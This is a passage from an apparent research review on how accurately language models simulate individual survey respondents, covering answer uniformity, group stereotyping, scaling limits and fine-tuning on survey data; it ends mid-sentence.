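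Researchers could separate the explanations further by showing the language model how other participants, with their own records, had answered the same item. If it then predicted as well as the regression, it had lacked knowledge of how the clues relate to the answer; if it didn't, it was failing to use what it had read. To learn how much is absent from the records, researchers would also need to collect new kinds of information and check whether any predictor improves. Su and colleagues suggest asking people how they handled past situations with the same trade-off as the target decision. Their four fixed follow-up questions, which included ones about a forced compromise and a broken rule, partly did this. GPT-5 often cited the answers, but its predictions were no more accurate.

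## Why do simulated respondents give more uniform answers than people?

A model that can't tell two people apart will usually predict the same answer for both. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the twins than among the people they imitated for 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 new twin studies. Ahn and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the predictions for each item by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as people's answers. The median ratio was 0.63 in the 19 studies, 0.58 in Twin-2K-500 and 0.49 in SocSci210.

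In the 2016 election survey, the ratio was 0.99. This may be partly because the predictions came from GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained to be an assistant. But the comparison covers only four items, and two of them are about party and ideology, which a persona predicts unusually well. The narrowest answers, on SocSci210, came from a model that had been further trained on real people's answers, so post-training can't be the only influence on spread.

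The predictions differ from the human answers in shape as well as spread. Ahn and colleagues looked at skewness, which measures how far answers trail off to one side. Across the items in the 19 studies, the skewness of the predictions correlated at 0.397 with that of the human answers. When they narrowed the human answers to match the predictions, the correlation was 0.754.

### One best guess for everyone

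Suppose 100 people share the same persona, and 60 of them agree with a statement. A model that has learned this split exactly, but always gives the most likely answer, will answer "agree" all 100 times. It is right about 60 of the people, but the simulated poll shows 100% agreement instead of 60%.

The model could instead draw each answer at random, with a 60% chance of "agree". The split would then be about right, but expected accuracy would fall to 52%. If the model knows nothing else about these people, the only way to reach 60% is to give everyone the same answer. Tuning a simulation for individual accuracy may therefore make its answers more uniform. Peng and colleagues' best twins ran with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, so that the model chose its most likely output.

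Random draws restore the disagreement only if the model's probabilities are realistic. One of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested typically put more than 99% on a single option, and with a 99–1 split, about 99 in 100 draws give the same answer. Raising the temperature to $T$ replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 2$, a 99–1 split becomes roughly 91–9. But if the model is 99% sure of its answer both on a question that divides people 60–40 and on one where 99% of them agree, no single temperature can match people's answers to both.

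Another approach is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which models came closer to human opinion when they stated the distribution directly than when they generated 30 answers in a row. So models can contain information about disagreement that their simulated answers don't show. But stated percentages don't show who disagrees. The same paper cites an argument that a match with published survey totals can't show whether a model simulated respondents or estimated the population directly.

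### What post-training does to disagreement

Rewarding a model for replies that people prefer can turn a modest preference into near-certainty. In a common form of this training, developers look for the model that earns the most reward without moving too far from its starting point. If the starting model gives reply $y$ the probability $p_0(y)$ and the reward for that reply is $r(y)$, the ideal result is

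$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how heavily the training penalises moving away from the start.

Suppose the starting model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, and 60% of the people rating its replies prefer "agree" to "disagree". The usual method of converting such comparisons into rewards gives "agree" an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With $\beta$ = 0.1, training raises the odds of "agree" from 1.5 to about 86, a probability of 98.9%. The trained model almost always answers "agree", although the starting model and the raters were both split 60–40. This case is simplified, since developers mostly reward helpfulness rather than survey answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of reply that raters slightly prefer.

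In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of training affects simulation. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic games and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. It tests whether a model can predict how a group's answers divide among the options, not how each individual answers. In 7,167 test cases, the group is everyone who took part in a given dataset. The other 6,343 cases cover narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, on questions where groups differ.

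The score starts from the total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an equal share for every option, then

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and equal shares score 0. The formula makes one-sided predictions cheap on some questions and very expensive on others. Here is the score for a prediction that everyone agrees:

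| People's answers | Distance from the prediction | Distance from equal shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% agree, 5% disagree | 0.05 | 0.45 | 89 |
| 60% agree, 40% disagree | 0.40 | 0.10 | −300 |

In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance from equal shares across the whole dataset, which makes single questions less extreme.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means its predictions were about 59% as far from the human answers as equal shares for every answer option would have been. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

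Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, improved scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuned models score better because they follow the task's instructions more closely, but lose accuracy because they concentrate their probability on fewer options. This concentration lowers scores only slightly on a question like the one in the first row of the table.

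Post-training doesn't necessarily make models worse at simulating people. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.61, about twice the base model's 13.34, and the tuned version of OLMo-2 32B scored 19.80, compared with 15.90 for its base model. Some of that advantage may come from how Hu and colleagues collected the predictions. They read base models' token probabilities directly but had tuned models state percentages, because that worked substantially better for tuned models. A company that has the same tuned models answer as one person at a time wouldn't get the benefit of stated percentages.

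### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Uniformity within groups can make the differences between groups look larger or smaller than they are. In this example, a model has exact figures for how two groups divide on two questions, but gives each person the most common answer in their group.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
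| Question 1, model | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Question 2, people | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Question 2, model | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model exaggerates the smaller gap and erases the larger one. What matters is whether the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%.

The overall spread can hide this problem. For an answer $Y$ and a group $G$, the total variance splits into variation within groups and variation between them:

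$$\text{Var}(Y) = E\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid G)\right] + \text{Var}\left(E[Y \mid G]\right)$$

If "agree" counts as 1, "disagree" counts as 0, and the groups are the same size, the human answers to Question 1 have a variance of 0.25, of which only 0.01 lies between the groups. The model's answers also have a variance of 0.25, but all of it lies between the groups. The simulated poll therefore has the right average (50% agree) and a spread ratio of exactly 1, even though everyone in a group gives the same answer.

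Chen and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration on attitudes linked to identity. They describe the simulated population as a caricature in which who people are dictates what they think, whereas many researchers worry that models erase the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured the link between group and answer with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when group membership determines the answer. On Question 1, it would be 0.2 for people and 1 for the model. In one prompt format, the median V for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.152 higher than the human figure on the General Social Survey and 0.160 higher on the World Values Survey.

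Always choosing the most likely answer may not be the whole cause, because the exaggeration appeared in essentially every model and prompt style Chen and colleagues tried. A model may also overestimate how much groups differ. When a persona includes little beyond "conservative, 58, Texas", the model has to rely on the associations those words have in its training text, and people probably write about typical or outspoken conservatives more often than about lukewarm ones. Suchecki and Florès found that their models' answers followed the typical answer for a person's profile more closely than real people's answers did, which fits this account.

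Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported similar problems in September 2026 after testing whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both can happen in the same survey. For example, everyone in one group and no one in another could agree with one statement, while everyone in both groups agrees with a second.

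Simulated respondents can also give overly uniform answers about what they know, for a different reason: developers train assistants to be knowledgeable, not to share people's gaps in knowledge. When Bafna and colleagues simulated Baltimore residents, almost all the simulated residents claimed some knowledge of a neighbourhood that more than half of the real residents knew nothing about. Stereotyping can't explain this kind of error if the simulated people in every group are equally well informed.

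Some studies find that models exaggerate differences between groups, but *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models given respondents' demographic records made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but reduced or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. Hu and colleagues also found that models had the most trouble simulating religious and ideological groups.

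*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, they erased differences in reported lived experience, such as access to services, while sharpening differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

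The models' answers for each group were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Like the item-mean baseline, this group version has the advantage of using human answers. But models could do worse than this baseline just by exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another support a policy. The average, 50%, is two points off for each. A model that predicts 65% and 35% has the right average and identifies the more supportive group, but is 13 points off for both.

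Ratto's results suggest that the models didn't reliably get even the pattern right. The models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A policy analyst could reach a different conclusion about a group by switching models. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues similarly found that twins of individuals were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

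Stereotyping can also make simulated opinions correlate too strongly. Suppose a second question divides the two groups exactly as Question 1 does, and that within each group a person's two answers are unrelated. Across both groups, real people's answers correlate at only 0.04. The simulated answers correlate perfectly, because everyone in the simulated Group A agrees with both statements and everyone in the simulated Group B rejects both. Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared the correlations among 52 attitude items in 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey and concluded, in the words of their title, that "Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems".

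### Why a realistic spread can make predictions worse

The obvious repair is to make the simulated answers vary as much as people's do. Whether this helps to predict individuals depends on whether the added variation tracks real differences between them. Set the variance of people's answers to an item at 1, and suppose the model gets the item's average right. If its predictions have a spread ratio of $k$ and correlate with the answers at $r$, the mean squared error is

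$$\text{MSE} = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

The average correlation in the 19 new studies was about 0.2. With $r$ fixed at that level, the error depends on the spread as follows.

| Spread ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (item mean for everyone) | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.63 (the twins' median) | 1.14 |
| 1 (same spread as people) | 1.60 |

The squared error is lowest when the spread ratio $k$ equals the correlation $r$. A model that can only slightly distinguish people should make only slightly different predictions for them, and it beats the item mean only if $k$ is less than $2r$. The twins' answers therefore vary too little to look like a human population, but still more than they should given how little they reveal about individuals. This is probably one reason the item-mean baseline beats them, though the published scores use absolute rather than squared errors.

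Even a perfect predictor of people's stable views would have a spread ratio below 1, because people's answers also contain noise. In the Twin-2K-500 retest, 61.2% of the variance was stable, so the predictor's ratio would be the square root of 0.612, or about 0.78. To simulate a realistic set of answers from a population, a researcher would have to add the noise back, which would make the predictions for each person less accurate.

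Some methods produce more realistic distributions. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compares its own method, PARADE, with other methods on World Values Survey questions about competition and satisfaction with the political system. Several of these concentrated their predictions on a few options, while PARADE came closer to the human spread. But PARADE simulates the values of demographic groups, not of particular people. In the 19 new studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered less of the person-by-item signal than it had before training.

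## Would larger models trained on more text close the gap?

Larger models will probably get better at estimating how people who fit a description tend to answer. But a model can't learn from more training text how one person differs from others who fit the same description, unless the text includes something about that person. The limit on what scale can achieve is therefore low for short personas and higher for long ones, and we don't yet know how quickly larger models approach the higher limit.

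### What training can reduce

Next-token training minimises a model's log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next. The same score works for survey answers. Let $X$ be the persona and the question, $Y$ the person's answer, $p$ the true shares of each answer among people who fit the persona, and $q$ the model's probabilities. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, splits the expected loss into two terms:

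$$E\left[-\ln q(Y \mid X)\right] = H(Y \mid X) + E_X\left[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The first term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows only $X$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true shares and positive otherwise. Training can reduce the KL divergence, but reducing the conditional entropy requires more information about the person.

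Suppose 60% of people with a given biography say yes to a question. A model that predicts 80% has an average loss of −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2, or 0.778 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A perfect model predicts 60% and has a loss of 0.673 nats, which is the entropy of the answers. Now suppose the biography includes one more fact, which splits these people into equal halves, and 90% of one half and 30% of the other say yes.

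| What the model knows | Average loss | Accuracy of its best guess |
|---|---|---|
| The biography, but it thinks 80% say yes | 0.778 | 60% |
| The biography and the true share, 60% | 0.673 | 60% |
| The biography, one more fact and the true share in each half | 0.468 | 80% |

Training the first model to perfection removes all the loss that training can remove, but it doesn't make any more of its answers correct, because the model guesses "yes" for everyone both before and after. The extra fact raises accuracy by 20 points and raises the correlation between predictions and answers among these people from zero to 0.61.

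It is well established that loss has a floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separated an irreducible loss, which estimates the entropy of the data, from a reducible loss that shrinks predictably as computing power increases. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) likewise describes successful training as driving the divergence to zero, so that the loss converges to the conditional entropy. It also notes that conditioning on more data never increases entropy. A longer persona therefore can't make an ideal predictor less accurate on average, but it can make a real model less accurate. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, a free-text persona improved some models' estimates of differences between political parties and worsened others'.

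Majumdar calls the part of the entropy that no extra context could remove "subjective", which is misleading for surveys. A lasting taste for very spicy food is subjective in the ordinary sense, but a researcher could ask about it and give the model the answer. Only the noise in people's answers, 38.8% of the variance in the Twin-2K-500 retest, would remain no matter how much context the model had.

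Current models have not reached the floor. On the General Social Survey questions, Chen and colleagues measured log losses of 0.84 to 1.03 for the language models and 0.81 for the demographic lookup table. The table used the same seven traits, so the entropy given those traits is probably no higher than about 0.81, and the models' divergence is at least 0.03 to 0.22. Better training could reduce that divergence, but removing 0.03 to 0.22 would only lower the models' log loss to the table's, and the larger models already roughly match the table's accuracy.

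### What web text contains about people

The identity applies to whatever distribution the model trains on. If the model trains on web text, perfect training produces a perfect model of web text, and web pages rarely list someone's age, job and family alongside that person's private answers to a survey.

Plenty of web text is personal. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens by format. It also measures how the mix changes after a quality filter from DCLM, a project that builds training text for language models.

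| Format | Share of web text | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Blogs and comments make up almost a third of the sample, so it contains plenty of opinions, but few of them seem to be linked to information about the rest of the person's life. A comment about immigration rarely comes with the writer's age and occupation, and pages written to describe a person are about 1% of the text. User reviews are among the most direct records of people's tastes, but the filter cuts their share by about a third.

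Standard training makes the link harder to learn. Developers shuffle documents and treat them as independent, so if someone writes a blog post about her divorce and a review of a restaurant, the model has no information that the same person wrote both. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*. They continued the next-token training of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on texts by 117,656 authors, keeping each author's texts together. They then fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal representations. The table shows weighted F1 scores out of 100.

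| Task | Ordinary model, without the author's other texts | Ordinary model, with them | Retrained model, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation of a blogger | 47.5 | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| Stance in a tweet, on topics such as abortion | 64.3 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

For occupation, most of the gain came from including more of the person's writing. For stance, the ordinary model did slightly worse with the extra writing, and only the retrained model improved. This suggests that how developers arrange the training text matters as well as how much of it they use. But the classifier's input could include a tweet by the person on the topic, so the task was to recognise a stated opinion, which is much easier than predicting one the person hadn't stated.

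Many people keep their opinions to themselves. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared Americans' tweets with the same people's survey answers during the pandemic. Only 14% of respondents gave a Twitter name. Of the 15,160 valid accounts, 7,943 had ever posted and 1,338 had posted about vaccines.

The researchers read a sample of the tweets and judged where each person stood. They did well with people who had firm views. For example, when they judged someone to be against vaccines and that person was not neutral in the survey, they were right more than 90% of the time. But they almost never recognised neutral people, even though 44% of respondents were neutral about vaccines. This category included everyone who was only somewhat likely or unlikely to get vaccinated, and even careful human readers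 couldn't identify their views from the tweets.

More text of the same kind won't correct this. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same biography support a policy, and supporters post about it twice as often as opponents. Then 75% of the posts are supportive, and a perfect model of the posts will predict 75%. Its loss on the 100 people is 0.727, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicts 60%. Training a model on ten times as many posts would only bring its prediction closer to 75%.

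### Evidence that scale helps

Despite these problems, simulation does improve with scale. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a source of training text (DCLM), but training them took anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At each level of training compute, Ziems and colleagues took the model with the best balance of size and amount of training text, and recorded its loss on three tasks.

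| Source | What the model predicts | Fit of the trend (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a demographic group's answers divide among the options | 0.85 |
| Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments | A participant's next choice, from their earlier ones | 0.97 |
| Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study | A person's answer in 2019, from their answers since 1986 | 0.88 |

Loss fell steadily with compute on all three. The r² values measure how closely the models' losses follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. They don't mean that the models explained 97% of people's choices, since loss can fall in a perfectly straight line and still be high. But the trend is good evidence that ordinary training on web text teaches a model something about how people answer and behave, though nobody designed it to do so.

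Ziems and colleagues then tested whether models that score higher on general benchmarks are also better simulators, using 35 open base models from 2024 or earlier with up to 70 billion parameters. For opinions, the answer depended heavily on the country. General ability explained 60% of the differences between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

The amount of text about a country may be the reason. In a sample of a billion tokens from the training text, ten large Canadian cities were mentioned 27,107 times and ten cities in Myanmar 761 times. Across the regions compared, the number of mentions correlated at 0.7 with how well a model's general ability predicted its accuracy at simulating respondents. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, simulation also roughly improved with model size, but the gains shrank among the larger models.

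Ziems and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers who study well-represented populations should start investing in simulated surveys. They expect simulation to become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying people in places like Canada and China.

### What a perfect score on opinions would mean

That conclusion doesn't extend to predicting individuals, because the opinion task scores groups. Ziems and colleagues defined each group by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and whether people lived in a town or the countryside. They measured the KL divergence between each group's real answers and the model's probabilities. This is only the second term of the identity, so the score leaves out the entropy. In the earlier example, a model that knows 60% of people say yes would get a perfect score of zero and still be wrong about 40% of them.

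Even for groups, the most striking forecast is too optimistic. Ziems and colleagues estimate that with as little as 83 times the compute, the best open model's average divergence from the real answers in Myanmar could fall from 0.48 to near zero. They base this on a slope of −0.25 from the compute tests. A divergence of 0.48 is about what a model would get by predicting that 94% of a group says yes when 60% does.

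They calculate the 83 as $10^{0.48/0.25}$, which would be correct if every tenfold increase in compute took 0.25 off the divergence. But the scaling law that they state elsewhere in the paper relates the logarithm of the loss $L$ to the logarithm of the compute $C$:

$$\log L = \beta \log C + \alpha$$

With $\beta = -0.25$, using 83 times the compute multiplies the divergence by $83^{-0.25}$, or about 0.33, which reduces it from 0.48 to roughly 0.16. That is like predicting 84% when the truth is 60%. Getting down to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute. The other reading of the slope can't hold at 100 times the compute, because the divergence would be negative, which is impossible. The corrected figures are rough too, since the slope comes from small models and the starting point from a different one.

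Sampling error also keeps the score above zero. Some of the groups have as few as 30 respondents, whose answers won't exactly match those of the population they represent. For a question with $K$ options and $n$ respondents, a model that knew the population's true shares would still have an expected divergence of about

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

which is 0.05 for four options and 30 people.

Using smaller groups to get closer to individuals increases the error. In a group of one, the "distribution" is a single answer, and the divergence from it is the log loss on that answer, which includes all the entropy that the group score left out.

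### Forecasting one person's answers

Americans' Changing Lives is a better test of individual prediction. For example, a model might get a person's answers about how often they attended religious services in 1989, 1994, 2001 and 2011, along with their answers to related questions, and predict their answer for 2019. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65% right with a loss of 0.9. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take more than 1,000 times the compute. They put the upper limit on accuracy at 77% if current trends continue.

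The 77% appears to come from extending a straight line between loss and accuracy until the loss reaches zero. Accuracy rises five points for every 0.36 drop in loss, so a drop of 0.9 would add 12.5 points to 65%, giving 77.5%. This isn't a measured ceiling on how predictable people are. A model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy would be 100%, and the line must bend somewhere before that. The loss can't reach zero anyway, because people's answers aren't fully determined by what they said before.

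For the same reason, the trend between compute and loss can't stay straight. The scaling law that Ziems and colleagues use has no lower limit on loss, and models this small wouldn't necessarily show one. If the entropy is 0.673, and the rest of the loss starts at 0.5 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, the total loss falls from 1.173 toward 0.673 but never below it.

| Compute (operations) | True loss | Straight line through the first and third points |
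|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.173 | 1.173 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.027 | 1.041 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.736 | 0.571 |

Over the range that the 85 models cover, the line is never off by more than about 1.4%, which would be hard to notice in real, noisy results. But by 10²⁴ operations, it predicts a loss well below the entropy, which no model could achieve.

The panel results don't show whether 65% is good, because Ziems and colleagues compare the models with one another but not with a rule that repeats each person's most recent answer. That rule might do very well for something as habitual as attending religious services. They also don't separate attitudes from habits and circumstances, so we can't tell whether subjective answers improve more slowly.

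### Where people differ from one another

Accuracy on some of the psychology experiments should improve quickly with scale. In one, participants repeatedly choose between options that pay out different rewards, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that 40 times the compute would raise the best accuracy from 72% to 90%. But for at least a third of the tasks, they don't expect scale alone to improve accuracy.

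The four tasks with the best trends involve choosing between options with independent rewards that don't drift over time. A model can predict many of these choices by working out which option gives high rewards, since most participants are trying to do the same. Several of the weak tasks depend on how people differ, for example in their willingness to take risks or wait for a reward. We would expect this pattern if scaling mostly improves a model's knowledge of people in general. But Ziems and colleagues found the pattern after seeing the results, and other weak tasks have different problems, such as rewards that depend on one another in complicated ways.

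Ziems and colleagues tested whether larger models would do better if they were trained directly on the experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 16 million tokens of transcripts, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. On two tasks with strong trends, larger models did significantly better than smaller ones. Only one of five tasks with weak trends showed a significant benefit from size. That task measured willingness to wait for rewards among psychology students at a university in Arizona. The researchers think the original models had seen too little text about people like these students.

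The other four curves were roughly flat. Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone isn't enough for these tasks, at least over the range they tested. But the identity allows two explanations for a flat curve. Larger models may be unable to learn the pattern, or even the smallest model may already have learned everything predictable, leaving only entropy. The second explanation could well apply to choices between gambles, because a person's appetite for risk can change from one session to the next. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how consistently the same people make the same choices. The test also used only 520 transcripts across all the experiments, so a modest benefit on any one task could have gone unnoticed.

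### Testing scale on individual survey answers

The direct evidence about survey answers is much less encouraging than the results for groups. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared how well Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters matched individual answers in four American and German surveys. Their scores never differed by more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smaller model did better on a German survey from 2025. Those two sizes cover only a narrow range. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested a far wider range, including some of the newest models of 2026, but their eleven-field profiles contained too little information for a better model to gain much.

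Long personas leave more room for a better model to improve predictions. The regression on the Twin-2K-500 records explained about three times as much of the variation between individuals as the twins did, so a better model could in principle match the regression with no new information about the person. Results for averages won't show whether models are making this improvement. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* found that agreement on averages and signal about individuals don't consistently improve together with newer models and richer personas.

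Overall loss won't show it either, because the individual signal makes up so little of it. If answers follow a bell curve, a predictor that explains a share $R^2$ of the variation between people can lower the loss by at most

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - R^2\right)$$

For the twins' 5.28%, this is 0.027 nats, compared with 0.083 for the regression's 15.35% and 0.473 for the retest ceiling of 61.2%. A model could easily cut its loss by 0.1 nats just by estimating the average answers better, so we would see loss improve with scale even if the model got no better at telling people apart.

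Researchers could test this directly by giving a family of models like the 85 the same personas and scoring each model twice, first on its forecasts for each person and then with all those forecasts replaced by their average. The difference between the two losses is the individual gain, or how much the model improves by tailoring its forecasts to each person. Twin-2K-500 would be a good dataset because its ceiling is known quite precisely. Ahn and colleagues put the 95% interval for the retest correlation at 0.602 to 0.623. The full personas are probably too long for the smallest models, so researchers would have to start with extracts and lengthen them as the models grow. If the individual gain levelled off early with short extracts but kept rising with long ones, missing information would be the main obstacle for short personas, and larger models would be worth paying for only when researchers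 know a lot about each person.

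## Does training on people's answers, or longer reasoning, close the gap?

Training on survey answers helps a model most when the training data includes other people's answers to the question it is being tested on. Training helps less with questions that aren't in that data, and so far it has barely helped with new people in new studies. Longer reasoning has also helped little.

Researchers may call any of three tests prediction on unseen data. Suppose the survey question is whether people should need a permit to buy a gun.

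- New people, known questions: the model trains on a thousand people's answers about gun permits and predicts another person's answer.
- Known people, new questions: the model trains on Anna's answers about other topics and predicts what she thinks about gun permits, a question that nobody in the training data answered.
- New people in new studies: the training data contains neither Anna nor the question.

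A regression can do the first task, but it needs other people's answers to the target question. A language model can also use the question's wording, so it can help more with the other two.

### When other people have answered the question

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, predicted survey answers using 68,846 people's responses to 3,699 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree, and about two-thirds of the questions were about attitudes. Alpaca, a small open language model that they left unchanged, converted each question's text into numbers, and a trained layer condensed these to 50. Training also produced 50 numbers for each respondent and 50 for each survey year, and a small network combined all three sets to estimate the probability that the respondent would agree. A respondent's numbers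 depend on their other answers, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers.

The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last column is the share of predicted averages within five percentage points of the real ones.

| What is missing from the training data | AUC | Averages within 5 points |
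|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to the question | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to it in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers to it in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The language model was hardly necessary for the first task. Matrix factorisation, a standard method that fills gaps in a table from patterns in the other entries, scored 0.856 without using the question text. Its score fell to 0.807 when a whole year was missing, so the question text and survey year were more useful in that case.

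These scores reflect knowledge of both people and questions, because the two answers that the AUC compares can come from different questions. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers in the second task, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720. About three-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing therefore didn't depend on who was answering, while the rest came from what it had learned about individuals. The model didn't rely on near-duplicate questions, since removing the 50 questions most correlated with the target barely lowered the AUC.

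In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of task with far less data. In a South Korean survey, people had rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 74 respondents and tested it on the other 1,392. For each person, they calculated how much higher the true claims scored than the false ones, then correlated the predicted differences with the actual ones.

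The best prompt without training reached a correlation of 0.31. Ordinary training, in which the model writes its answer as text, reached only 0.17, but training with a small classifier in place of the text output reached 0.37. The 0.37 is encouraging for such a small sample, although the personas included measures of open-mindedness and trust in intuition, which are fairly close to what the study was predicting. Choi and colleagues also didn't test an ordinary regression on the same 74 people, which might have done as well.

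### When nobody has answered it

The AUC of 0.701 in the last row of the table is well above guessing, but some of that margin again comes from predicting which questions most people agree with. Training also gave no clear advantage over prompting here. On the 2018 survey, Kim and Lee's model got 67.2% of such answers right, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4o prompted with a persona and ten of the respondent's answers, though a second measure of accuracy slightly favoured the trained model. The comparison was somewhat unfair in GPT-4o's favour, because the researchers chose the ten answers most correlated with the target question, which they couldn't have done if nobody had answered it.

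*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports one of the best results on new questions. Ziaei trained models on answers from 12 countries to 15 World Values Survey questions, then tested them on six other questions. The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open assistant with 70 billion parameters.

| Prediction | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before survey training | 49.7% |
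| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% |
| Tulu 3 after survey training | 57.9% |
| Most common answer in the person's country | 63.2% |

The trained model beat the overall majority answer even though it had not trained on anyone's answers to the test questions. But it could have done so just by learning how countries differ, and it still did worse than predicting that each person would give their country's usual answer. The personas also summarised people's values using indices from the same survey, so some personas may have contained strong clues to the answers.

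The training also made the predictions more uniform. The spread of predictions for people in the same country answering the same question fell from 64% of the human level to 50%, and in Nigeria it was 11%. Ziaei tried to avoid this in a smaller model by rewarding it for matching the distribution of answers. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread fell from 73% of the human level to 21%.

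Two attempts to train digital twins went worse. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the 19 new studies. Toubia and colleagues lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 of the participants. Ahn and colleagues compared both trained models with their untrained versions.

| Before → after training | GPT-4.1, 19 new studies | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 |
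|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
| Correlation between predicted and human item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, on a 0–100 scale | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

After training, the first model's answers varied almost as much as people's, but they contained less information about each person. The predicted averages also got worse, which suggests that these two training runs damaged the models more generally, so I wouldn't conclude that training on answers always destroys information about individuals.

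### A separate adjustment for each person

Another approach is to adjust the model itself for each person. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, do this with 20 to 40 of a person's survey answers. They first train one shared adjustment on everyone's answers and break it into a set of directions, the columns of the matrices $U$ and $V$. For person $p$, each matrix of model weights then becomes

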